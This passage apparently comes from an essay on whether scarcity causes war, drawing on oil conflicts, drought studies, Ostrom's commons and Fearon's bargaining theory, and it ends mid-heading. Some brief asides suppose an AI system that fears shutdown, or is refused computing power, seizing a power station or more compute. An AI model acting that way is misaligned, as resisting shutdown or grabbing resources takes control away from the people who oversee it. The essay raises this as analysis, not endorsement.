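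This may not contradict Meierding, because "conflict" here includes blockades, seizures and clashes as well as wars. Such uses of force occurred in 5.2 per cent of the observations, and full wars in only 0.4 per cent, so most of the effect could be what Meierding calls spats. The result also lost statistical significance when Caselli and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. They attribute this to the small number of oil discoveries and border changes in their data, but it is also possible that some hostile neighbours just happen to have oil near their borders.

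Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, used data on more than 600,000 exploratory wells to make that comparison. Governments choose where to drill, but whether a given number of wells finds a giant field is largely luck. Kikuta mapped the areas that more than one state could claim under international norms, for example because a state had once owned the land or because the sea boundary was unclear. Giant discoveries in these areas raised the yearly chance of a militarised dispute by 11.69 percentage points. Discoveries elsewhere had no clear effect. The result held when Kikuta left out fields within 100 kilometres of a border.

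Again, the increase was mainly in minor clashes, with no effect on war. Two Chinese gas fields in the East China Sea illustrate the importance of a claim. Pinghu, discovered in 1983, and Chunxiao, discovered in 1995, lie very close together, but only Chunxiao was near enough to the disputed area for Japan to claim it. Valuable resources seem to aggravate ownership disputes more than they create them.

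### Other ways oil leads to war

Oil can cause wars even when no one is trying to seize it. In his 2013 article "Fueling the Fire", the political scientist Jeff Colgan describes eight ways oil can lead to war, only one of which is fighting for reserves. Others include clashes over shipping routes and pipelines, oil money that pays for foreign rebels, and wars to stop one country from dominating the oil market. Colgan estimates that a quarter to a half of the wars between states since 1973 were connected to at least one of the eight.

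The petro-aggression argument is that a leader with oil revenue can buy off opponents at home and so take greater risks abroad. Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, reports that oil exporters get into militarised disputes much more often than other states, and argues that those with revolutionary governments are the most prone to them. Kikuta cites later work which found that Iran and Iraq account for that pattern, so it may have more to do with those two countries than with oil.

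Meierding accepts in her concluding chapter that most of these routes are possible and says that her findings don't rule them out. But these routes give little support to the argument that scarcity causes conflict. For example, a government whose oil wealth leads it to attack a neighbour isn't short of oil.

### Japan in 1941

Japan is a harder case for Meierding's argument. It imported 80 per cent of its oil from the United States in 1937, according to *Financial History* (2020). When Japan moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, which in practice stopped American oil sales. Japan had enough oil in stock for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began its conquest of South-East Asia, including the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

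Walker (2024), in *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance*, treats the Pacific conflict as a war for the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. According to Defense Priorities' summary (2020), Rosemary Kelanic's book *Black Gold and Blackmail* also holds that Japan fought to seize oil territory because it anticipated an embargo. Meierding counters that Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and needed the oil for that war. Without the war in China, she argues, Japan would not have attacked the Dutch East Indies.

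She is probably right about that, but oil is still part of the explanation. Japan could have ended the shortage by giving up much of what it had conquered, but its leaders preferred a wider war. The war in China explains why they wanted so much oil and why the United States stopped selling it to them. The embargo helps explain why they attacked when they did, before their oil ran out. The shortage helped turn a regional war that Japan had already started into a war with the United States.

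The world also had plenty of oil in 1941, but Japan ran short because its rival the United States, by far the largest producer, refused to sell to it. A shortage imposed by a rival may be more dangerous than one caused by geology, because the country that suffers it knows whom to blame and may expect worse to follow.

### Kuwait in 1990

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was more than a simple theft of oil. Iraq had enormous reserves of its own, and its complaint was that there was too much oil on the market. It had come out of its eight-year war with Iran deep in debt, and Kuwait refused to cancel Iraq's war debts. Kuwait was also producing more than its agreed quota, which helped to push down the price of oil and left Iraq with less money.

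Meierding thinks this explanation is correct but incomplete. Records American forces captured in 2003 show that Saddam had long believed the United States wanted to remove him. He saw Kuwait's behaviour as part of that plan and concluded that conquering Kuwait was the only way left to survive. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) traces his fear to the end of the Cold War. Saddam expected that for about five years the Soviet Union would be too weak to restrain the United States, and he thought America and Israel would use that time to destabilise his government.

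Private records are better evidence of motive than speeches, although dictators can deceive themselves in private too. Even if fear was Saddam's main motive, he still chose to deal with it by seizing a neighbour's oil wealth, and Meierding's own account gives oil a substantial role as the means. She argues that a state attempts an oil gambit only when its leader believes captured oil could help it resist a threat to its existence, a neighbour is weak enough to conquer, and every other way to raise oil revenue has failed. States rarely meet all three conditions. An AI system that expected people to shut it down, and thought more computing power would protect it, would meet the first condition even without a general shortage.

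### When a shrinking stock becomes a bigger prize

Past oil wars may be a poor guide if the world has never come close to running out of oil. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, considers what could happen as a resource runs out. Caselli and colleagues describe it as a model of trade and war between a resource-rich country and a resource-poor one. The resource-poor country can keep buying the resource or invade and take what is left. Its choice depends largely on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent.

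If the elasticity, ε, is constant, the price is proportional to Q^(−1/ε) and the value of total sales is proportional to Q^(1−1/ε), where Q is the quantity sold each year. The table shows what happens when the quantity halves.

| Elasticity | Price | Total value of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (inelastic) | 4 times as high | Doubles |
| 1 | Twice as high | No change |
| 2 (elastic) | 1.41 times as high | Falls by 29 per cent |

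If buyers can't easily do without a resource, a smaller supply is worth more in total than a larger one. A war that wasn't worth fighting when the resource was plentiful may then become worthwhile as it runs out, provided the cost of invading stays the same. If buyers can switch to something else, there is less to gain from a war as the supply shrinks.

Markets can increase the risk of war over oil. Each private oil company ignores the effect of its own pumping on that risk, because the effect is tiny. If the companies expect an invasion, they have a reason to sell their oil before they lose it, which uses up the stock sooner. The government of the resource-rich country can sometimes prevent war by slowing extraction and controlling prices. But it can't commit to keep offering good terms, and in some cases its controls cause a war that a free market would have avoided.

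The model gives the best theoretical support for the step from scarcity to war, but the history of oil hasn't yet matched it. Meierding found no classic oil wars even at very high prices. Kikuta cites one study that linked high oil prices to more conflict between states and another that found the opposite. One reason the model hasn't matched the history may be that demand for oil is much less inelastic over decades than over months. Drivers who have to fill their tanks this week can buy electric cars in ten years. The model is most worrying for a resource that has no substitute and that a government can capture intact.

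### When buying is cheaper than conquest

Suppose a supply of oil is worth V to a country and would cost M to buy. Buying leaves the country better off by V − M. If it attacks instead, it has a probability p of capturing the oil in working order. It also pays C for the invasion and occupation, and loses T in trade and sanctions. Attacking is better only if

p × V − C − T > V − M

With invented figures in billions of dollars, let V be 100, M 60, C 30 and T 20, and let p be 60 per cent. Buying gains the country 40 and attacking gains it 10, so it buys. Attacking would gain it more only if the bill rose above 90. An ordinary shortage therefore has to raise the price a long way to make conquest attractive, and even further if wells are easy to sabotage or the country has a lot of trade to lose.

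An embargo changes the answer because the country can no longer buy. It now compares a gain of 10 from attacking with a gain of zero from not attacking. T may also fall, because the embargo has already ended much of the trade that war would have destroyed. Japan was in roughly this position in 1941, except that it could also have bargained for an end to the embargo.

More trade doesn't always make peace more secure, either. Schneider (2010), in *Economics and Conflict*, warns that the simple argument rules out war by assumption, because it treats war as irrational. He also describes work by James Fearon in which gains from trade make peace more valuable (a larger T in the inequality) but also increase the wealth a conqueror could capture (a larger V).

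By this comparison, access to markets would matter for AI at least as much as the total supply of electricity or chips. A system that could pay for both, and expected people to keep selling, would have the same reason as most oil importers to put up with high prices. If people refused to sell to it at any price, building more power stations would not remove its motive to seize one.

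## How institutions decide whether scarcity turns violent

A country that buys oil instead of invading for it relies on rules. The seller must own the oil, the payment must go through, and somebody must be able to punish cheating. Institutions are such rules together with the means of enforcing them. Property law is an institution if courts apply it, and so is a village custom about whose cattle drink first if neighbours fine people who break it. A safety net is one if poor families can claim the money, and political representation is one if a minority's ministers can stop a law that would ruin their region.

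Institutions might explain why researchers find a link between scarcity and violence in some places but not others. Mach's panel of experts ranked weak states and inequality between groups among the main causes of civil conflict, well above climate. But the ranking doesn't show how institutions and shortages affect each other.

### Mediators and moderators

Suppose two villages share a well, a council decides who draws water and when, and the rains fail. In one version, families stop trusting the council, it collapses, and fighting follows. The council is then a mediator, because the drought causes violence by destroying it. In another version, drought has no effect on whether a council exists, but villages with a council ration the water while those without one fight. The council is then a moderator, because it changes how much harm the drought does.

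Researchers test for a moderator by adding an interaction to the regression:

conflict = a + b × drought + c × council + d × (drought × council)

The effect of drought is b + d × council, where council is 1 if the village has a council and 0 if it doesn't. If b is 10 percentage points and d is −9, drought raises the risk of conflict by 10 points in villages without a council and by 1 point in villages with one. To test for a mediator, a researcher has to show both that drought weakens councils and that weaker councils lead to violence. Most statistical studies test only for moderators. Homer-Dixon's claim that scarcity undermines the state is about a mediator, which is one reason these studies have done little to confirm or refute it.

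*From Claims to Violence* reports that ethnic groups without a share of political power, and groups that lost status in the previous five years, are significantly more likely to end up in civil conflict. This is evidence about c, which is easy to confuse with d. It suggests that exclusion is dangerous with or without a drought, but it doesn't suggest that exclusion makes droughts more dangerous.

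### Commons that lasted for centuries

The best-known evidence that people can share a scarce resource peacefully comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared resources without private ownership or government control, the usual remedies for overuse. Some had done so for hundreds of years. Many economists had assumed that people would ruin any pasture or fishery they held in common, because each user gains from taking more while everyone shares the damage.

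In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids families to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Neighbours can easily check this by counting cows. Around Valencia, in dry eastern Spain, farmers have run their own irrigation canals since the Middle Ages, and a court of farmers still meets outside the cathedral on Thursdays to hear complaints. When the river is low, they take turns. In a severe drought, canal officials give priority to the crops that most need water. The farmers therefore don't have to work out how to share the water when they are most afraid of losing their harvest.

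Ostrom found eight conditions that the long-lived systems tended to meet:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most users can help to change the rules.
4. The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
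6. Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. The government lets them make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

Monitoring and small penalties matter because most people will obey a rule only if they think others obey it too. A farmer who takes water out of turn in a desperate week pays a small fine and stays in the system, and his neighbours see that the rule is enforced. Ostrom also examined failures, including Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where most of the conditions were missing. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for her list of conditions.

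Ostrom's evidence bears only indirectly on violence, because she studied whether the resource and the rules had survived, not how many people had died, and a fishery can collapse without anyone fighting over it. She also chose her main cases because they had lasted, whereas Gleditsch criticised studies of scarcity and war for choosing cases that had ended in conflict. The evidence suggests that rules made in advance moderate the effect of a shortage, but it can't show how much violence they prevent.

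Scarcity also seems to be why many of these rules exist. Ostrom thought that users were unlikely to organise while a resource was plentiful, or once it was too damaged to be worth saving. Between those extremes, a shortage can lead people to build an institution that then keeps the peace, so an institution can mediate the effect of scarcity and still reduce violence.

The irrigators she studied were neighbours of roughly similar strength who expected their grandchildren to use the same canal. A fine works on someone who would suffer if cut off from the water. It would do little to restrain a party that could take the whole river, and MIRI pictures a superintelligent AI as that kind of party.

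### Drought and political exclusion

*Civil conflict sensitivity to growing season drought* (von Uexkull, Croicu and colleagues, 2016) examines which ethnic groups in Asia and Africa fought the state after growing-season droughts in their own territory between 1989 and 2014. Under most conditions, drought had little effect on the short-term risk that a group would take up arms.

The two exceptions were groups that depended on farming and politically excluded groups in very poor countries. Local drought made sustained violence more likely among both. Dependence on farming and political exclusion both affect how drought influences violence, but only exclusion is an institution. Von Uexkull and colleagues think that drought and conflict each leave a group more vulnerable to the other. Farmers in a war zone may be unable to reach a market or repair a canal, so a dry year hurts them more, and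 hunger then gives them less reason to stop fighting. The finding is about wars that continue, so it lends little support to the idea that drought makes peaceful groups rebel.

Differences between neighbouring groups also seem to matter. In *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel describe a finding by Andrea Guariso and Thorsten Rogall that ethnic conflict in Africa was especially likely when a politically disadvantaged group received less rain than a more advantaged neighbour. They also describe a laboratory experiment in Nairobi in which people sat in hot or cool rooms and played a game that let them destroy other players' winnings. Players from politically disadvantaged ethnic groups became more destructive in the hot room. The experiment tested heat, not scarcity, so exclusion may make people react more strongly to any kind of stress, though a game is weak evidence about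 rebellion.

Political exclusion is one of several conditions that the literature links to scarcity turning violent. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* also lists existing grievances, governments' failure to respond, and a lack of wells, dams and irrigation.

### Herders and farmers in Africa

About a fifth of Africans get most of their income from livestock, and many of them move their animals with the seasons. In the wet season, these herders graze cattle on poor land while farmers grow crops on better land nearby. After the harvest, they bring the cattle onto the fields to eat what is left of the crops, and the manure fertilises the farmers' soil. Customary rules about routes, timing and water have supported this arrangement for generations.

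The arrangement between herders and farmers breaks down if the grass fails early. The herders then have to move before the harvest, and their cattle trample or eat standing crops. McGuirk and Nunn (2024), in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa*, tested how often this leads to violence. They divided the continent into 7,722 squares and followed them from 1989 to 2018, using the same kinds of fixed effects as the study of African mines. For each square, they measured rainfall in the neighbouring ethnic group's territory.

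When rainfall on the land of a typical mobile herding group was one standard deviation lower, the chance of conflict in a nearby square rose from 3.5 to 4.3 per cent, an increase of about 24 per cent. The same shortfall made almost no difference if the neighbours were not mobile herders, and rainfall in the square itself also made almost no difference.

Several other results fit the explanation. The extra violence occurred mainly on farmland and during the growing season, when cattle do the most damage. It appeared only if the neighbours were mobile and kept livestock. Temperature in the herders' territory had no such effect, so irritability in hot weather is an unlikely cause. McGuirk and Nunn did not track the herds, so the early migration is an inference. Even so, this is some of the best statistical evidence that people fight over a scarce resource itself, in this case grass and water.

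McGuirk and Nunn found that the effect of rainfall on this violence hardly changed when they took each group's religion into account, even though some of the violence looks religious because the herders are mostly Muslim and the farmers more often Christian. They also estimate that one standard deviation more rain over the period would have reduced conflict involving jihadist groups by 31 per cent.

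They then asked whether the effect depended on who held power in the capital. They used a dataset that scores each ethnic group from 0, for groups shut out of national politics, to 5, for groups with a monopoly of power, and calculated the share that belonged to mobile herders. In a third of cases the share was zero, and the median was 9 per cent. For conflicts in the Uppsala data, the effect of a rain shortfall is proportional to

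0.0158 − 0.0458 × herders' share of power

The effect is at full size when the share is zero, falls to about an eighth of that at 30 per cent, and disappears at about 34 per cent. The table shows how the chance of conflict changes when rainfall is one standard deviation lower. Its figures are not directly comparable with the 24 per cent above, which describes the median herding group. ACLED is a second dataset that also records clashes in which nobody died.

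| Situation in the country | Uppsala data | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| Herders hold no national power | +58 per cent | +82 per cent |
| Herders hold about 30 per cent of power | +7 per cent (not significant) | −7 per cent (not significant) |
| Little conservation land | +29 per cent (borderline) | +1 per cent (not significant) |
| Much conservation land | +52 per cent | +26 per cent |

Herders usually can't graze their animals on conservation land, which leaves them with fewer places to go in a dry year. Protected areas seemed to reduce this kind of violence within an ethnic group's territory, but they pushed it into other parts of the country. McGuirk and Nunn found no sign that agricultural aid reduced the effect. They point out that an irrigation project can make matters worse for herders by turning pasture into fields.

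The result for political power is the most striking but the least secure. McGuirk and Nunn call it "merely correlational", since countries where herders have influence may differ in other ways that keep the peace. They measured power in the year before the rain, which makes it less likely that conflict had already changed who was in government. Herders can also hold a large share of power without power being divided fairly. Mauritania has the highest score in the data, 61 per cent, and its Moorish elite took the Senegal riverbank from black farmers in 1989. Herders with political allies may suffer less violence because the government listens to them, or because farmers no longer dare to resist.

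If the first explanation is right, shortage is most dangerous when one side has no recognised way to defend its interests. AI systems would be in that position under current law, which is one argument for giving them legal rights. But an AI system short of computing power may have no deadline comparable to that of the herders, whose cattle will starve within weeks if they aren't moved.

### Paying people through bad years

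A safety net is easier to study than political power because governments introduce it on a known date, often in some districts before others. The largest example is India's rural employment guarantee, which entitles rural households to 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. *Development for Peace* notes that people can enforce this right in court, and that the scheme covers about 70 per cent of the population and costs about 1 per cent of national income. It began in 200 of the poorest districts, many of them in areas where Maoist rebels, known as Naxalites, were fighting the state. SabrangIndia reports 5,235 casualties in that war between 2007 and 2013.

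The economist Thiemo Fetzer compared the link between monsoon rain and violence before and after the scheme reached each district. A monsoon with 10 per cent less rain cuts farm output by about 4.5 per cent, according to Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary*. Before the scheme, poor rains also lowered wages and increased violence. Afterwards, participation in the scheme rose by about 4.6 per cent when rainfall was 10 per cent lower. Farm wages stopped falling in bad years, and the link between rain and violence disappeared.

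In the earlier model of the recruit's decision, the scheme supports w, the income he gives up by fighting. Better harvests could have had the same effect, but *Public works programs and agricultural risk* (Taraz 2022) found that crop yields became more sensitive to low rainfall under the scheme, possibly because farmers with a guaranteed income took more risks. Drought therefore did at least as much damage to crops as before but no longer led to more violence. This is strong evidence that a safety net can moderate the effect of scarcity on violence, and that bad monsoons had led to violence through lost income rather than the shortage of rain or grain.

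*(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* also found a large long-run fall in Maoist violence, but overwhelmingly in districts whose local government could already run the scheme. A legal right to work is of little use if nobody opens the work site or pays the wages. The scheme therefore depended on capable local government, and the places most at risk of violence were probably the least able to use it.

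The evidence from Mexico is weaker. Garg, McCord and Montfort (2020), in *Can Social Protection Reduce Environmental Damages?*, used death certificates from more than 77,000 small localities between 1998 and 2012. A day that was 1°C hotter raised the chance of a homicide by roughly 2 per cent. Payments from the Progresa programme supplied about a quarter of poor rural households' income. The paper compared places that only just qualified for the programme with places that only just missed out. In this first version of the paper, the payments removed between half and two-thirds of the effect of heat on homicides.

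The published version, *Can social protection reduce damages from higher temperatures?* (Garg, McCord and Montfort, 2025), is less hopeful. It reports that the link between heat and violence returned to its old level within five years, although the payments continued. *The Unintended Consequences of Conditional Cash Transfer Programs for Violence* argues that such programmes can have side effects that cancel or even reverse any reduction in violence. The Mexican study also provides little evidence about scarcity. Heat can't ruin a harvest within hours, so the payments must have changed how people reacted to heat itself.

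Christian, Hensel and Roth (2019), in *Income Shocks and Suicides*, found that cash transfers in Indonesia cut the suicide rate by 18 per cent. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* adds that the link between poor rainfall and suicide shrank by two-thirds. This shows that the payments relieved distress after bad harvests, but the study didn't measure conflict, and most people in distress don't attack anyone. Better Indonesian evidence on conflict comes from a study by Nicolas Gatti and others, which Burke and colleagues cite. It found that low rainfall had a much weaker link with conflict in irrigated areas.

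Insurance might suit herders better than irrigation. Knox, Mysliwiec and Barnes (2025), in *Exploring the intersections between climate, governance & conflict*, describe two studies of livestock insurance that pays herders during droughts in Kenya and Ethiopia. The insurance reduced drought-related conflict, partly because fewer herders had to move. A steadier income can give people more to lose by fighting, but it can also fund the fighting. Vanden Eynde and Vargas, in *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict*, write that insurance that protects people in bad years may encourage them to raid their neighbours in good ones.

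### Darfur

In June 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, "began as an ecological crisis" that arose at least partly from climate change. A UN report that month showed that average rainfall at El Fasher, in northern Darfur, was about a third lower in 1976–2005 than in the previous 30 years. Jeffrey Mazo called Darfur the first modern climate-change conflict, and *An Analysis of Large-Scale Forced Migration in Africa* repeats the phrase.

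Drought is a plausible cause of the war in Darfur. As the north dried out, herders moved south and stayed longer, farmers fenced off land they had once shared, and the two groups clashed. In 2003 rebels from mainly non-Arab groups attacked the government, which armed Arab militias, the Janjaweed, to fight them. The militias burned farming villages across the region. By 2008 more than 200,000 people had died and more than two million had fled.

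In a 2008 paper, *Darfur: rainfall and conflict*, Michael Kevane and Leslie Gray found that rainfall in Darfur dropped abruptly around 1971 and showed no downward trend from 1972 to 2002. Comparing two 30-year averages had made an old, sudden drop look like a recent decline. A lasting shortage can do harm slowly, so the drought may still have contributed to the war, but it doesn't explain why fighting broke out three decades later, in 2003. Kevane and Gray also looked at other African countries and concluded that a drop in rainfall decades earlier was a poor predictor of large civil wars.

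Burkina Faso suffered the same severe Sahel droughts in the 1970s and 1980s, and its herders and farmers also compete for land, but it had no civil war in the following decades. The insurgency that began there in the mid-2010s spread from Mali after the rains had partly recovered.

In Darfur, the government dismantled much of the system for settling disputes. Chiefs had traditionally controlled access to each group's homeland, admitted outsiders as guests and arranged compensation after fights. A 1970 law made unregistered land the property of the state, and in 1971 the government abolished the chiefs' formal powers, which it later restored only partly. In the 1990s it split Darfur into three states, leaving the Fur, the largest group, a minority in each. It also gave Arab leaders new posts in the homeland of the Masalit. When local fighting broke out, the government tended to arm one side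 instead of sending police.

Alex de Waal, who had studied Darfur's famine in the 1980s, made this point in reply to Ban. He accepted that drought had changed how people lived and made it easier for the government to recruit militias, but he blamed the government's use of those militias for turning local disputes into a war. A difference within Darfur supports him. Many Janjaweed came from northern camel herders who had no recognised homeland, while the cattle-herding Rizeigat of the south, who had one, largely stayed out of the early fighting. Secure land rights may have reduced the drought's effect, but the north was also drier, so we can't tell from this comparison how much was due to land rights and how much to rainfall.

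There is a reasonable case that drought was a cause of local disputes in Darfur, but a poor case that it was the cause of the war. According to *The nexus of climate and conflict in the Lake Chad Region*, studies of the wider region before 2012 tended to present climate as a direct cause of conflict, while later ones give more weight to corruption, food prices and bad government.

### Syria

In a 2015 paper, Colin Kelley and colleagues linked Syria's civil war to a drought between 2007 and 2010, the worst in the instrumental record. They estimated that climate change had made a drought of this severity two to three times as likely. Harvests failed in the north-east, and as many as 1.5 million people moved to the edges of cities that were already short of jobs and services. Protests began in March 2011, and the government's violent response led to civil war.

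Jan Selby, Omar Dahi, Christiane Fröhlich and Mike Hulme challenged every step of this argument in 2017. They found no clear evidence that climate change had contributed to the drought. They thought the figure of 1.5 million migrants was far too high and preferred estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 families, which would be 240,000 to 360,000 people at six to a family. Many Syrians had also been leaving farms for years before the drought. Selby and his co-authors found no solid evidence that the migrants played a significant part in starting the unrest. The protests in Dara'a, where the uprising took off, followed the arrest and torture of boys who had painted slogans against the government.

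Kelley's team replied that they had called the drought a contributing factor, not the sole cause. That defence is fair, but it makes their claim much weaker. Almost anything that made Syrians poorer before 2011 contributed to some degree. The drought would need to have had a larger effect than that to support the premise that shortage makes violent conflict likely.

In *The Origins of the Syrian Conflict* (2020), the political scientist Marwa Daoudy puts most of the responsibility on the state. For decades the government had encouraged farmers to grow wheat and cotton with well water, so the water table was already falling when the rains failed. From 2005 the government moved towards a market economy and began to withdraw support from the countryside. In May 2008, in the middle of the drought, it raised the price of diesel, which farmers needed to pump water and take crops to market, from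 7 to 25 Syrian pounds a litre. It then cut fertiliser subsidies.

India gave rural families a new source of income in dry years, and the link between drought and violence disappeared, while Syria took away an old form of support during a drought. The contrast is consistent with the idea that safety nets moderate the effect of shortage, though two countries are too few to prove it.

The drought also affected Syria's neighbours. Jordan and Lebanon had no civil war at the time, and in Iraq violence fell steeply in 2008 and 2009, when the drought there was severe. Tunisia, Egypt and Libya had uprisings in the same months as Syria but had not had the same drought. Defenders of the drought theory could answer that Syria's neighbours are not a perfect test because north-eastern Syria was unusually dependent on rain-fed wheat. In that case, the effect of drought would again depend on other conditions,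 some of them the result of policy.

The Conversation's *Link between climate change and armed conflict is exaggerated* (2016) warns against using climate change to "naturalise" wars such as Syria's. If bad weather caused the war, the government that fired on protesters looks less responsible for it.

### When scarcity damages the institutions

A long shortage may itself weaken institutions, which is a serious objection to explaining war and peace by institutions alone. If it does, a researcher who compares only countries with equally strong governments will miss part of the effect of scarcity.

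Suppose a district's government fails in 10 per cent of ordinary years and 30 per cent of drought years. Suppose also that the risk of war is 2 per cent when the government works and 12 per cent when it has failed, whether or not there is a drought.

| | Government works | Government has failed | Overall risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 90 per cent of cases | 10 per cent of cases | 3 per cent |
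| Drought year | 70 per cent of cases | 30 per cent of cases | 5 per cent |

Drought raises the overall risk by two-thirds. But the risk is 2 per cent in districts with a working government and 12 per cent in districts where it has failed, whether or not there is a drought. A regression that held the quality of government constant would therefore show no effect of drought. Holding income constant hides the effect in the same way.

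*New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* reports that studies tend to find larger effects of weather on conflict when they cover longer periods and allow for more delay, as one would expect if repeated shocks gradually wore down incomes or governments. It also finds that in Africa, heat has a much smaller effect on conflict in richer countries. Since warming may slow growth in poor countries, they could stay vulnerable for longer. VoxDev's *Climate-conflict poverty traps* (2025) describes new projections of this feedback loop between low growth and conflict. The loop runs mainly through income, however, and there is much less evidence that drought destroys courts or parliaments.

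In Sudan and Syria, the decisions that did the most damage to rural institutions came too early for the shortages to explain them. Sudan's government took away the chiefs' powers in 1971, about when the rains first dropped and well before the famine of the mid-1980s, so hunger can't have been the reason. Syria's farmers were emptying their aquifers long before 2007, and its market reforms also came before the drought. The drought may have contributed to Syria's fuel price rise of 2008, though, because a government losing farm income had more reason to cut subsidies.

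Mauritania's land law is still the clearest example of scarcity changing an institution. The law helped determine whether scarcity led to conflict, but the elite deliberately rewrote it. If that pattern is common, the institutions most at risk in a shortage are those that protect weak owners from strong buyers.

A slow shortage gives people time to build new institutions. Valencia's irrigators had centuries to refine their rules. If AI developers caused an electricity shortage within a few years, people would have much less time. However, most rich countries already have regulators and grid operators with the authority to ration power in an emergency.

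## Why rivals fight instead of dividing a scarce resource

A grid operator can ration electricity in a shortage because the law lets it punish anyone who takes too much. Nobody has that authority over two countries, or over a government and a strong rebel army. But the lack of such an authority doesn't by itself explain why they fight, since both would usually lose less by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce.

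Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the question of why rivals fight instead of making a deal as the central puzzle about war. Many scholars had thought they could explain a war by showing that a leader expected to gain more from it than they would lose. Fearon replied that such a leader should still accept a deal worth as much as the war, and that the enemy should be willing to offer one to avoid its own losses. To explain a war between rational opponents, researchers therefore have to find out what prevented the deal.

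### The range of acceptable deals

Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy a fifth of it. The winner would get 80 and the loser nothing, so each side expects 40 from fighting. Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 is better than war for both. If A gets 45 and B gets 55, for instance, A has 5 more than it would expect from war and B has 15 more.

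In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be what war costs A and B, all as fractions of the resource's value. Both sides prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

p − a < x < p + b

In the example, p is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever war is costly. Fearon's proof also assumes that the two sides can divide the resource in any proportion, and that neither prefers an even chance of getting all of it to a guaranteed half.

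### Secrets and bluffs

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If A and B each put their own chances at 70 per cent, each expects 56 from war, and nobody can divide 100 so that both get 56.

Fearon doesn't think disagreement fully explains why rivals fight, because the two sides could compare what they know and correct their estimates. But each side has a reason to lie about its strength. A weak country may get a better offer by claiming to be strong, so its rival learns little from the claim. A country that is strong may be unable to prove it without revealing its war plans.

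Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, and in 1903 they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. The Russians would not have believed them if they had claimed to be stronger than they looked, and revealing how they planned to fight would have made it harder to win.

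Actions are more convincing than words if they involve some loss or risk. A government that mobilises its army shows that it is serious, because a government that was bluffing might not take the risk. But mobilising is convincing only because it makes war more likely.

Rivals' ignorance about each other is a poor explanation for long wars. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that rivals who have fought for several years usually know each other's strength quite well. He also notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. If ignorance had been the only obstacle to a deal, learning more should have made one easier to reach.

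### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even rivals with no secrets can face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both but at least one can't be trusted to keep it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

The equivalent in war is a large advantage for whoever attacks first. If a surprise attack wins 70 per cent of the time in the example above, each side expects 56 from launching one. Satisfying both would take 112, so no division of 100 can do it, even though they agree on every number. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare, but smaller ones still narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

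A shift in power causes a similar problem. Suppose the resource is a river worth 100 a year, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. A has an even chance of winning today, but next year its chance will rise to 80 per cent. From then on, A can demand 64 a year, which is what it would expect from a war, and leave B with 36, whereas B expects 40 a year if it fights now. A would promise B 40 to avoid the war, but next year it will have no reason to keep its word.

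A could offer B the whole river this year as compensation. That isn't enough if B cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. In that case, Powell shows, B will fight if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. With d at 0.2, B fights if A's chance will rise by more than 25 percentage points. B may not expect A to attack next year at all. It fights because it expects the terms of peace to get worse.

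Resources can cause such shifts because they are often a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to demand more, and the result was a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. Fearon similarly explains the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991 as an attempt to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to dictate terms to its customers. Egypt has a comparable worry that Ethiopia could promise to release Nile water in a drought and then refuse when the drought comes.

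Powell adds that keeping the peace can be too expensive. If A and B must each spend 15 a year on weapons to deter the other, an even split leaves each with 35. A war that removed the threat for good would give each an expected 40. Both might then choose to fight, even if their relative power never changed.

### Goods that lose their value when divided

Some disputes are about things that are hard to share, such as a throne or a holy site. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, gives the example of an AI training system so powerful that whoever controls it will eventually dominate the world. Splitting its computing power would destroy that advantage, so rivals might fight over the whole system.

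Fearon doubts that many disputes are over something truly indivisible. One side can pay the other to give up its claim, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Where such solutions seem impossible, the reason is usually politics rather than the nature of what is in dispute.

Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A and B each have an even chance of winning a war, they could toss a coin for the whole resource instead. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, and the winner would get 100 instead of 80. But the loser might refuse to accept the result. In Hendrycks's example, the loser would have to let a rival gain permanent control over it, which is a very hard promise to keep.

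### How a shortage changes the range

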